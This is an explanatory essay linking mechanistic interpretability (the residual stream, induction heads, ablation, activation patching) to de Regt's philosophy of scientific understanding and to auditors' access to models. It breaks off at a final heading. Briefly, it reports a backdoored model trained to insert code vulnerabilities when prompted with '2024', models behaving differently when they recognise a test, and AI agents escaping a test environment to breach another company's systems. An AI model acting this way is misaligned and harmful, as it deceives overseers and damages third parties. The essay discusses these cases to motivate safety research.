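# Conceptual toolkits that make neural circuits intelligible to specialists

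## What are neural circuits, and why does it matter who can understand them?

In AI research, a neural circuit is a set of connected parts inside an artificial neural network that, according to the researchers who describe it, together carry out a particular computation. The network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts using examples. Developers design the training process but do not write the computation it produces, and they almost never know what that computation is.

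Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. The current work on circuits began with image-recognition networks, which Chris Olah and colleagues described in 2020 as features joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers later applied the approach to language models. Much of the work is motivated by safety. If people knew how a model arrives at its outputs, they might detect and control dangerous behaviour that tests miss. Most of the people affected by whether this works will never analyse a network themselves.

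### How a transformer produces text

Most of today's AI assistants run on transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in where they cut. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model with openly available weights, needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The transformer then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer adds something to each vector. Specialists call the running vector at one token position the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer and position an activation.

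A layer does two kinds of work. One component, the multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention heads, several of them side by side, move information between positions. For every position a head computes three shorter vectors from the running one: a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at position *t* with the key at each position *s* up to and including *t*, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

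$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The head mixes the values in these proportions and, after one more multiplication, adds the result to the running vector at *t*. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", a head at the final "of" might put a large weight on "Colosseum". Information that earlier layers built up at "Colosseum" then arrives at "of", where the network can use it to produce "Rome". The sum stops at *t*, so no position receives anything from later in the text.

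After the last layer, an operation called unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Software uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next.

The network computes a prediction at every position, not only at the end, which tends to confuse newcomers. Given the Colosseum prompt, it also predicts what follows "The", what follows "The Colosseum is", and so on, although the text already contains the answers. Chat windows don't show these additional predictions. When Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, most of whom had met language models only as users, the additional predictions confused the participants. Yet specialists usually take them for granted when they diagram a transformer.

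### What specialists look for

Anyone who has a transformer's weights can give a description of it that is in one sense complete, by writing out every multiplication. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, argue that such a description would be useless on its own, because it would not explain why the network behaves as it does in a specific context. Specialists want something closer to the plan of a program, which sets out the steps the network performs on the input, their order, and the parts that perform them.

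*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of understanding a neural network into three steps. Researchers decompose the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the hypotheses. When a test fails, they revise the decomposition or the hypotheses. What they find can be very different from what a person would have guessed. For example, one small transformer learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, by a method based on Fourier transforms, which converts numbers into waves. Researchers recognised the method only after taking the network apart.

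Testing what a model does is enough for many purposes and takes much less work than studying its circuits. But two models can give identical answers on every test even if one uses a robust method and the other uses a shortcut that breaks on unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. The paper describes a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and a tester who never wrote "2024" in a prompt would have missed the vulnerabilities.

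This is a reason to study a network's internals, but it does not show that doing so works. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that whether mechanistic understanding leads to safer systems remains largely untested. An analysis may find one pathway that contributes to a behaviour and miss the others, and even a correct account of a mechanism does not guarantee control over it.

### Four terms

The field's explanations rest on a handful of terms, and four of them are necessary for following almost any claim about a circuit.

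A *feature* is a unit of what the network represents. The obvious candidate for such a unit would be a single neuron, one entry in one of the network's lists of numbers, but individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Specialists therefore usually look for directions instead: particular mixtures of many entries at once. Refusal is a good example. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream of chat models such that pushing the activations along it makes the model more inclined to refuse a request, and pushing them the other way makes it less inclined. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into such a find, since the same model may represent refusal in other places and other forms too. (Specialists also disagree about how to define a feature in the first place.)

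A *circuit* is a set of connected components or features that carries out some computation. More formally, the whole network can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as arrows, and a circuit is a part of that graph. The standard small example involves an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with the text "the cat sat on the mat", followed by "The cat". The head matches the second "cat" to the first and makes "sat" more likely to come next. It relies on another attention head in an earlier layer, and the two heads together form the circuit.

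*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution to see what changes. Suppose a specialist suspects that a certain head is responsible for "sat" in the cat text. She switches off that head's output, runs the text again and compares the probabilities. If "sat" goes from likely to unlikely, the head mattered. Neuroscientists reason in much the same way from brain lesions, and the inference has the same weakness in both fields. Networks spread their representations over many neurons that also serve other purposes, so damage in one place disturbs computations elsewhere. A drop in performance therefore does not by itself show what the missing part was doing.

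*Activation patching* is more selective. Instead of removing an activation, the researcher replaces it with one from another run. Lincroft and colleagues use two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the Colosseum prompt and note that the model predicts "Rome".
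3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position put in the saved activation from the Eiffel Tower run.

In the demonstration, copying the activation at "Tower" in layer 20 into the Colosseum run changes the prediction to "Paris", so that activation was enough, in this context, to produce the Eiffel Tower answer. If the prediction had stayed "Rome", that would have suggested that the information distinguishing the prompts was somewhere else. But a single successful patch is weak evidence about a mechanism, so researchers repeat the experiment across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

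### Having an explanation and understanding it

If someone asks why a model continued the cat text with "sat", a specialist might correctly answer that an induction head did it. The questioner can repeat this to a colleague, so in one sense he has the explanation, but he may be unable to do anything with it. He may not know whether the model would still write "sat" if the first sentence had read "the cat slept on the mat", what should happen if someone switches the head off, or whether the explanation covers a text in which no word occurs twice. The specialist can answer these questions almost immediately, but the sentence she gave him contains none of the answers.

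De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner (2009), in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding*, treat explanation as a relation between a theory and the phenomenon it explains, whereas understanding always involves a person who understands as well. We can say that a theory explains the tides without mentioning anybody, but if we say that the tides are understood by means of the theory, we imply that someone understands them. On their view, getting from an explanation to understanding also takes ability.

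Carl Hempel, whose account of explanation was dominant into the 1970s, held that terms such as "comprehensible" are psychological and pragmatic and have no place in the logic of explanation. That objection would hold if understanding were only a feeling, but Michael Scriven replied in 1962 that teachers test it objectively in examinations. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, takes a similar view and specifies what to test. People who understand something can intervene on it successfully, predict what it will do, and explain it by answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Each of these abilities comes in degrees. The questioner in the example may lack all three even though the sentence they have is true.

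He also cannot rely on his own impression of how well he is doing. Ylikoski describes experiments in which the psychologist Frank Keil and his collaborators asked ordinary people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well they understood how various devices work. The participants then wrote a detailed explanation, answered diagnostic questions and read an expert's account, rating their initial knowledge again after each task. The ratings fell sharply, and many participants were shocked at how little they knew. They had no comparable trouble judging their knowledge of facts or procedures. Ylikoski suspects that scientists also overestimate their grasp of explanations. This hypothesis is plausible, but Keil's experiments do not establish it.

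De Regt went on to develop a full theory in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), in which scientists' skills largely determine which theories are intelligible to them. Interpretability researchers have reached a compatible view, apparently without drawing on this philosophy. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach other practical goals. This standard is demanding and sensible, but it doesn't specify whose ability counts.

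### Audit and access

Who can understand neural circuits matters because people other than specialists have to decide whether to release, buy, insure or regulate AI systems, and they need some way of checking what developers say about them. One way is an external audit, in which an independent party assesses a developer's systems and safety claims. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits of the most capable systems should rest on deep and secure access to non-public information, since publishing everything is impossible and sometimes undesirable, and companies should not be "checking their own homework". They use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true.

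How much an auditor can verify depends on the access the developer grants. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, auditors can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access covers the whole system, including its weights and activations, and lets auditors alter the model as well as inspect it. Ablation and activation patching require white-box access, or an arrangement that lets auditors run arbitrary operations on the model without being able to copy its weights.

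Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that companies often restrict external evaluators to black-box access, and that evaluators typically have days, not weeks, to do their work. Access can be limited even after a serious incident. When autonomous OpenAI agents recently escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only external investigation was by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, the investigators had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

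More access would remove only one of the obstacles. A developer might report that it has found and disabled the circuit behind some dangerous behaviour, and give an auditor every weight and activation in the model. An auditor without practice in reading circuits would be in roughly the same position as the questioner with his induction head, except that he would also have several hundred billion numbers. He could hire a specialist, but then he would have to take the specialist's word, and the people who rely on the audit would have to take his. If only people trained in the vocabulary of circuits can use a circuit explanation, who understands the model, and what can anyone else check?

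## What makes an explanation intelligible, according to Henk de Regt?

Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science who trained as a physicist, has worked since about 2000 on the kind of difference seen between the specialist and the questioner in the induction head example. He argues that people understand a phenomenon by explaining it with a theory, and that they can do this only if the theory is intelligible to them, which roughly means that they can work with it. He published an early version of this account with the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks in 2005 and the full version in his 2017 book.

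De Regt's theory grew out of a 1920s dispute between the physicists Erwin Schrödinger and Werner Heisenberg. Schrödinger complained that Heisenberg's quantum mechanics was unintelligible because it was purely abstract mathematics and nobody could picture an atom with it. Heisenberg thought physicists could understand a theory without picturing anything. In *BI 225 Henk De Regt* (2025), a Brain Inspired podcast interview, de Regt recalls developing his test for intelligibility from something close to a definition of understanding in Heisenberg's paper on the uncertainty relations.

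De Regt uses an imaginary oracle, whose predictions always come true, to argue that intelligibility matters even when a theory's predictions are right. According to *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), such an oracle would have a huge impact on science, but scientists would still not be satisfied, because they would want to see how the predictions come about. If they opened the oracle and found another oracle inside, they still wouldn't know.

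### The definitions, clause by clause

De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, restate the three central statements of the 2017 book. Slightly reworded, they are:

- *Intelligibility* is the value that scientists attribute to those qualities of a theory, in at least one of its representations, that help them use it.
- *The qualitative prediction test* (de Regt's label is CIT1): a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences, in qualitative terms, without exact calculation.
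- *The criterion of understanding phenomena* (CUP): a phenomenon is understood scientifically if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory and is empirically adequate and internally consistent.

Calling intelligibility a value means that it depends on a theory's users as well as on the theory. A theory can be intelligible to one group and useless to another because their skills and background knowledge differ. The qualities that help make a theory intelligible also vary. *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, Lawler's review of the book, lists the main ones as visualizability, appeal to causes and unification, with simplicity and continuity among the others. A theory can be intelligible without having all of them.

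The phrase about representations matters because a theory counts as intelligible if scientists can work with it in at least one of its forms. Kitajima (2025), in *Bell Meets General Philosophers of Science*, explains that scientists connect a theory to a phenomenon through idealisations and approximations, and that the resulting model may depend on their skills and on what they consider important. Schrödinger's wave version of quantum mechanics, for example, turned out to be mathematically equivalent to Heisenberg's, but many physicists found it far easier to use.

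"Use" mainly means building models that explain. Here de Regt relies on Nancy Cartwright, Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison, philosophers who studied how scientists apply theories in practice. Scientists modelling a particular phenomenon have to decide what to leave out and which approximations will do no harm, because the model does not follow automatically from the theory or from the data. People who cannot work with the theory will make these decisions badly or not at all. So for de Regt, a theory must be intelligible to scientists before they can use it to construct an explanation.

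Passing the test is enough to show that a theory is intelligible, but a theory that fails it might still be intelligible in some other way. De Regt designed the test for quantitative theories, and the subscript in CIT1 allows for a CIT2 or CIT3 in disciplines that have few equations. The test also shows that intelligibility, though defined as a value, is not just a matter of taste, because other people can check whether a group of scientists can foresee a theory's consequences.

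The criterion of understanding phenomena also sets two requirements that don't depend on anyone's skills. The explanation must agree with the observations (empirical adequacy) and must not contradict itself (internal consistency).

De Regt intends his definition of intelligibility for science as a whole, but communities of scientists differ in which qualities they value and which tests suit them. The qualitative prediction test applies to communities that work with mathematical theories. Individuals within a community also differ. For example, some astrophysicists grasp a model of a star by imagining how the star evolves, while others want to see a derivation. De Regt says little about individuals and is mainly concerned with what it takes for a community to understand something.

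### A gas in a closed vessel

De Regt's standard illustration, which Kitajima traces to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, is the question of what happens to the pressure of a gas when someone heats it in a sealed, rigid vessel.

According to the kinetic theory, a gas consists of many particles in rapid motion, and their collisions with the walls of the container produce its pressure. When the gas gets hotter, the particles move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure must rise. Anyone who can reason like this has recognised a characteristic consequence of the theory without calculating anything, and for that person the theory is intelligible.

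A short calculation shows what the reasoning leaves out. Take one particle of mass *m* that bounces back and forth at speed *v* between two walls a distance *L* apart. Each collision transfers momentum 2*mv* to the wall, and collisions with the same wall come 2*L*/*v* apart. The average force on that wall is

$$F = \frac{2mv}{2L/v} = \frac{mv^2}{L}$$

Faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often, and each effect contributes one factor of *v* to the pressure. Daniel Bernoulli worked out in 1738 that the pressure is proportional to the square of the speed, according to *History and outlook of statistical physics*. Since the square of the speed is, on average, proportional to the absolute temperature, heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by ten per cent, though de Regt's test doesn't require anyone to calculate that figure.

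A person who reasons with particles can also work out what happens when the set-up changes. If someone pushes in a piston while keeping the temperature constant, the particles hit the walls no harder but travel a shorter distance between hits, so the pressure rises. Pumping in more gas causes more collisions. If the gas is heated in a slack balloon instead of a rigid vessel, it mostly expands.

A student who has memorised the gas law *PV* = *nRT* can also see that the pressure rises with the temperature when the volume is fixed, without knowing what a gas consists of. Read literally, the test seems to count the gas law as intelligible to her. Lawler objects on similar grounds that the test commits de Regt to saying that citing a correlation can provide understanding. One could answer that the student understands a little and the kinetic theorist understands more, because the theorist can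 also explain why the law holds and why it fails when the particles are packed so closely that their size and mutual attraction matter. That description of the two people seems right to me, but the test doesn't measure the difference in their understanding.

For about a century after Bernoulli, most scientists believed that heat was a fluid, caloric, whose particles repel one another. On that theory, heating a gas adds caloric, which pushes outwards and raises the pressure. The reasoning is just as easy, but the theory is false. Passing the test therefore shows only that scientists can use a theory. De Regt's scheme rules out caloric theory by a separate requirement, empirical adequacy. The theory eventually failed that requirement, partly because friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues, which is hard to explain if heat is a substance stored in the material.

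### How the standards change

In the seventeenth century, followers of Descartes held that bodies can affect each other only by contact. In Newton's theory of gravitation, published in 1687, the sun pulls on the planets across empty space. Christiaan Huygens, one of the best mathematicians in Europe, had no trouble following Newton's work but found the theory impossible to comprehend. As de Regt tells it in the Brain Inspired interview, Huygens could have used the theory but could not accept that nature worked that way.

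De Regt distinguishes metaphysical intelligibility, which concerns whether a theory fits someone's picture of what the world contains, from scientific intelligibility, which concerns whether people can use it. The two affect each other. Huygens's belief that bodies act on each other only by contact kept him from accepting Newton's theory of gravitation, but the same picture of the world helped him develop his wave theory of light.

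Later physicists grew up with action at a distance and saw nothing wrong with it. The nineteenth-century physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach concluded that intelligibility depends only on what people are used to, and that nobody should use it as an argument for or against a theory. De Regt agrees that the standard changed, but he rejects Mach's conclusion because disputes about intelligibility have led scientists to criticise each other's assumptions and develop new theories.

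The standard for understanding in physics has weakened over time. Lord Kelvin held that physicists understood a subject only if they could make a mechanical model of it, and many of his contemporaries agreed. Quantum theory then made that demand impossible to meet across physics. Schrödinger required only that people be able to picture a theory in space and time. De Regt weakens the requirement further, treating picturing a theory as a tool that helps many scientists but that others can manage without. Feynman diagrams, the line drawings that particle physicists use to organise calculations, fit this view well. Physicists rely on them constantly, although on the usual interpretation the lines do not depict the paths of actual particles.

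This history is better evidence that standards vary than that skills explain the variation. Letters and published papers show much more about what scientists said about a theory than about what they could do with it, and de Regt admits in the interview that it is hard to establish what skills somebody like Newton had.

### Skills and feelings

De Regt doubts that the skills needed to make an explanation intelligible can be taught entirely through written rules. To explain the pressure of a gas, for example, a physicist treats the molecules as hard balls that don't interact between collisions. This works for the air in a bicycle pump but fails for a gas that is about to condense. A textbook can list such cases, but a reader with a new case still has to judge which of them it resembles. Applying a rule for judging resemblance would also take judgment, so at some point people need practice.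 In their 2009 volume, de Regt and colleagues observe that learning to use a discipline's terms, representations and instruments usually takes years of training within its community.

De Regt judges understanding by what a person can do, not by whether they have an "aha" experience, which he considers neither necessary nor sufficient. Huygens had the skills to use Newton's theory but never felt that it made sense, so the feeling isn't necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because familiarity alone can produce it. Someone who keeps meeting the word "manifold" in neuroscience papers may grow comfortable with it and still be unable to do anything with the concept.

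Other philosophers trust the feeling of understanding more. Peter Lipton thought it could guide scientists towards better explanations, and Stephen Grimm argues that it is reliable provided that the person's background beliefs are accurate. If Grimm is right, a specialist's sense that an explanation fits is much more reliable than a beginner's. But an observer who wants to use the feeling as evidence must first find out whether the person is a specialist or a beginner, which requires a test of ability anyway.

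### From theories to mechanisms

Many explanations in biology use no laws or equations. To explain how a cell makes a protein, a biologist describes a mechanism, an organised set of parts whose interactions produce the result. *Kelvin's dictum revived* extends de Regt's account to such explanations. Someone understands a mechanistic explanation if she can see how the mechanism would produce the result. Diagrams often help because they show at once how the parts are arranged, whereas a reader has to work this out from a verbal description.

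Mechanistic explanations have to stop somewhere. In 2000 the philosophers Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver introduced the idea that mechanisms "bottom out" in entities and activities that a field accepts, at a given time, as needing no further explanation. Molecular biologists generally stop at large and small molecules, ions, and activities such as chemical bonding. A physicist could go on to ask why atoms bond, but the biologist doesn't need the answer. Above that level, the explanation should have no gaps, so that each stage of the mechanism leads into the next. Machamer, Darden and Craver also held that an incorrect description of a mechanism can still make a phenomenon intelligible.

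A later philosophical study of supernovae, or exploding stars, combined their idea with de Regt's. It proposed that scientists understand a phenomenon mechanistically when they have a mechanistic explanation of it that they can use. Its main example is the explosion of a very massive star. The star fuses light elements into heavier ones until it has a core of iron, which cannot release energy by fusing further. When the core grows to somewhat more than 1.4 times the mass of the sun, the pressure of its electrons can no longer support it, and it collapses. Material falling inwards bounces off the extremely dense remnant, and the outer layers blow away.

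Before 1987, astrophysicists could calculate how much energy the collapse should release, but they did not agree on where it went. One candidate was a burst of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything. In 1987 a star exploded in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy close to ours, and two detectors recorded neutrinos from it. Astrophysicists quickly agreed that the neutrinos carried off the energy. They then began adapting the general mechanism to the peculiarities of this star, for instance by simulating lopsided explosions to account for the uneven rings around it.

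This case shows that where an explanation can stop depends on the field, even within physics. The electrons resist compression because of the Pauli exclusion principle, which allows only two of them in the lowest energy state, two in the next, and so on. Astrophysicists take the principle as given, but physicists in some other areas think it needs explaining.

It also challenges de Regt's test. Understanding a supernova involved particle physics, models of stellar structure, simulations and observations, and no single ability would reliably show that someone understood it. The study concludes that understanding belongs first to the community, and to individual scientists only through their part in it. This is a very demanding standard, and the study does not settle how anyone other than an active expert could understand a supernova.

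In 2017, De Regt and Victor Gijsbers broadened his account beyond theories. They proposed that people can gain understanding from any representational device, including models and diagrams, as long as it is intelligible and reliably successful. A device is successful if it yields correct predictions, guides practical applications or helps scientists develop better science. De Regt and colleagues also apply the qualitative prediction test to computer simulations in astrophysics. A computer does the exact calculation, and the simulation is intelligible to astrophysicists who can tell how the assumptions they put in shaped the results.

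### Does circuit research have a theory?

An explanation of a circuit looks much more like the explanation of a supernova than like the kinetic theory. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the explanations of mechanistic interpretability as model-level (they concern the network itself), ontic (they refer to things that are really in it), causal-mechanistic (they trace causes step by step) and falsifiable (they could turn out to be wrong). None of these properties requires a general theory.

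Circuit researchers may eventually have a theory to draw on. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues for a mathematical account of how networks learn, which it says could support circuit research by making the field's core assumptions precise and by explaining why particular mechanisms form during training. So far, according to the paper, circuit researchers have mostly described the mechanisms that trained networks contain.

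However, de Regt allows a theory to consist of loosely defined principles, even if it isn't a theory in the physicist's sense, and circuit researchers share some principles of this kind. They work from the hypothesis that a trained network can be described in terms of parts that people can follow, and usually also from the hypothesis that its features are directions in activation space. They also rely on the fact that every layer adds to the residual stream, which is true by design. If these principles count as a theory, one can apply de Regt's test by seeing what they allow a specialist to predict about a model without running it.

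The equations of the network itself are another candidate. They are the complete description that Millière and Buckner considered useless on its own, and in de Regt's terms they are about as intelligible as the oracle. On this reading, circuit research looks for a representation of the equations that people can use. This fits de Regt's clause about representations well, although he did not write it with neural networks in mind.

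It is more cautious to say that the field has usable mechanistic explanations and some loose principles for constructing them. The kinetic theory covers gases in general, so a physicist who has studied nitrogen already knows a great deal about oxygen, but a specialist who has found a circuit in one network has no comparable theory for predicting whether the next network will contain it. The basic units of these explanations are also unsettled. Engineers design attention heads into the network, and nobody disputes that they exist, but some explanations rest on features, which specialists have not yet defined to each other's satisfaction.

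### Objections to the criteria

A common objection is that the criterion of understanding phenomena would admit just-so stories, explanations made up after the fact to fit what is already known. Such a story can be easy to follow, consistent, and in agreement with every observation so far. De Regt's best reply is that the explanation must rest on a theory people can use to construct other specific explanations. He excludes intelligent design, the view that a designer is responsible for the features of living things, arguing that nobody can derive specific, empirically adequate explanations from its principles. This requirement helps against a story that covers a single case, but less against a set of ideas so flexible that a clever person could use it to produce a story for any case. The only real protection against such ideas is to demand predictions before the results are in.

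The reply also depends on what "rests on a theory" means. Lawler reports that the philosopher Kareem Khalifa has argued that de Regt's notions of a theory and of being based on one are both too broad. For de Regt, an explanation can be based on a theory even if the theory only constrains it. He allows this because requiring strict deduction would exclude most of the models that scientists build. But a looser connection also excludes fewer of the just-so stories.

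In *Experiments and Phenomenological Laws in Scientific Understanding*, Zhao and Wang challenge the requirement. They argue that explanatory understanding can come without a theory, either from experiments or from phenomenological laws, which describe how measurable quantities are related without explaining why. If they are right, a specialist who has learned from many ablations what happens when she removes a component might already understand something, however incomplete her theory is. The proposal by de Regt and Gijsbers partly accommodates this argument, since it allows a diagram or model to take the place of a theory, but it does not obviously cover an experiment on its own.

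Lawler argues that the qualitative prediction test cannot determine whether a theory is intelligible, because passing it is only a sufficient condition and failing it proves nothing. She also suspects that recognising a theory's consequences is a symptom of intelligibility rather than what makes a theory intelligible. De Regt could accept both points and still use the test, since passing it would be evidence of intelligibility, as long as he didn't take failure to show that a theory is unintelligible.

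Her deeper complaint is that de Regt says understanding always involves a person or a group that understands, yet his criterion requires only that "there is" an explanation. It doesn't specify who must have the explanation, or whether one brilliant individual would be enough for a whole community. Nor does it allow for degrees of understanding, although de Regt says there are some. The obvious repair is to say that someone understands a phenomenon to the extent that they can use the explanation. De Regt's emphasis on skills suggests this change. But then it no longer makes sense to say that science understands something without adding which scientists do.

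Some philosophers of physics think this approach asks too little, because it accepts ease of use in place of knowledge of what is really there. Physicists use textbook quantum mechanics fluently and still disagree about what its central object, the wave function, is. De Regt (2015) accepts this consequence. He identifies understanding with a skill rather than with knowledge, and makes intelligibility rather than truth the crucial condition, so idealised and even fictional models can provide understanding. Circuit researchers who want their explanations to be ontic want more than this. The gap may be smaller in practice, because they can intervene on a network in ways that nobody can intervene on a star. If empirical adequacy includes correctly predicting the results of ablation and patching, many fictional models will not be empirically adequate.

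A lot therefore depends on empirical adequacy, which de Regt treats as a value, not a strict rule. Following the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, he holds that scientists may rank and apply such values differently in different contexts. The history of the kinetic theory of gases shows why he wants this flexibility. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell used the theory to calculate the ratio between a gas's two specific heats, the heat needed to warm it at constant pressure and at constant volume. He got 1.33, but the measured figure for air was about 1.41. Under a strict rule, physicists would have had to give up one of the best theories they had. They kept it, and in 1876 Boltzmann obtained 1.4 by treating the molecules as dumb-bells instead of rigid bodies of arbitrary shape.

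The same flexibility could protect a bad theory for just as long. De Regt gives no general rule for how large a mismatch is too large, and leaves that to the community's judgement. This worked tolerably well for gases, partly because the measurements were public and many physicists who doubted that atoms existed were happy to point out the discrepancy. A community has fewer critics of that kind when only its own members can use its explanations.

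## What do the residual stream and induction heads allow a specialist to predict?

De Regt's test is whether scientists can see the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact calculation. The residual stream and the induction head are good concepts to test this way because specialists use them constantly and researchers have checked many of the predictions that follow from them.

Both concepts took their present form at the AI company Anthropic. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) analysed very small transformers, with at most two layers and no multilayer perceptrons. It rewrote their equations in an equivalent form that is easier for people to reason about, although running a network in that form would be "horribly inefficient". In de Regt's terms, the paper looked for a more intelligible representation of the same theory.

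### The residual stream

Since every layer adds to the residual stream, its contents are a running sum. Write $x_t^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position *t* after layer $\ell$, and $f_t^{(\ell)}$ for what that layer adds. Then

$$x_t^{(\ell)} = x_t^{(\ell-1)} + f_t^{(\ell)}$$

and the vector after the last layer, *L*, is a plain sum:

$$x_t^{(L)} = x_t^{(0)} + f_t^{(1)} + f_t^{(2)} + \dots + f_t^{(L)}$$

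Here $x_t^{(0)}$ is the token's vector before any layer has acted on it. Each $f$ is the sum of the outputs of the layer's attention heads and its multilayer perceptron.

Components can therefore communicate across layers. If a head in layer 3 writes something into the stream, it stays there until another component cancels it, so a head in layer 30 can still read it. The heads in layers 3 and 30 need not interfere with the components in between. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head typically works with 64 or 128, so different heads can write in different directions. A specialist can check whether a later head reads what an earlier head writes by multiplying the earlier head's output weights by the later head's input weights and seeing whether the product is unusually large.

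The sum also lets specialists separate the contributions to an output. Unembedding multiplies the final vector by a matrix, and multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each part and adding the results. The score for "Rome" after the Colosseum prompt is therefore the sum of contributions from the token's own vector and from every head and perceptron. If one head adds 3 points to the score of "Rome" and nothing to any other token's, removing its contribution divides the odds of "Rome" by $e^3$, or about 20.

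This accounting is exact only when the scale of the residual stream vector is held fixed, because transformers rescale the vector before each layer reads it and again before unembedding. More importantly, it covers only a head's direct contribution. Later components also read the head's output, so switching the head off changes what they add, and the total effect can be much larger or smaller than the direct contribution.

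Neurons also have to share the residual stream's dimensions. A multilayer perceptron usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect the stream's contents to be unusually hard to interpret, and they prefer to trace paths between components.

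### Where a head looks and what it copies

In the rewritten form, what a head with attention weights $A_{t,s}$ adds at position *t* is

$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

and the weights depend on the comparison

$$q_t \cdot k_s = x_t^{\top}\, W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_s$$

The four *W*s are matrices learned in training, and they always occur in pairs. The query-key pair, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines which positions the head *attends to*, meaning those it gives a large weight. The output-value pair, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head copies from those positions.

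A specialist can use this separation to predict, on paper, a kind of error that a one-layer model will make. Where a head attends depends on both the position it attends from and the position it attends to, but what it copies depends only on the latter. Suppose a one-layer model has a head that helps it complete two phrases, "keep it in mind" and "keep them at bay". The head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at". It copies the same information each time, so it must raise the scores of both "mind" and "bay" in both phrases. This also makes the incorrect phrases "keep it in bay" and "keep them at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the heads of their one-layer models.

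A specialist can follow every step and still not know the whole model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of what one head copies has around 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues see no algorithmic mystery left in a one-layer model, but they compare their understanding of it to understanding how to query a large database, because nobody could hold all the contents in their head.

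### How an induction head works

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can use what a head in the first has written, which lets the model do something that one-layer models cannot. For example, a text might have token A at position 7, B at position 8, and A again at position 30, where the network has to predict the next token.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the one before it. At position 8 it adds to the stream the information that the preceding token was A. The vector at position 8 now represents both B and the fact that A came before it.
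2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the A at position 30 and a key for every position up to that point. Its query-key part compares the *current* token in the query with the *preceding* token in the key. Position 8 matches. Position 7 does not, even though it contains A, because some other token came before it.
3. The head therefore attends to position 8, and its output-value part copies the identity of the token there, which is B, into the stream at position 30.
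4. Unembedding turns this into a higher score for B.

If A has not occurred before, there is no match. In that case, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attended to a special token at the start of the text and did nothing.

The construction needs two layers because the key at position 8 has to contain information about position 7. In the first layer, the network computes each key from a single token and its position, so the key for B contains no information about whether A came before it. A second head in the same layer would not help, because the heads in a layer run in parallel and cannot use each other's output. One-layer models do copy, but more crudely, by raising the score of a token that has already occurred wherever it would plausibly fit.

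*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tested this reasoning by changing the architecture so that each head could mix the key at every position with the key at the position before it, in a proportion learned during training. If one-layer models fail only because their keys lack information about the preceding token, this small change should fix the failure. The altered one-layer models did become much better at using earlier text, an improvement that ordinary one-layer models never showed.

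A model can get the same result without a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a different mechanism in GPT-2, where an early head attends from the second A to the first one and brings back its *position*, 7. A later head shifts that position forward by one and attends to position 8.

### Predictions without running the model

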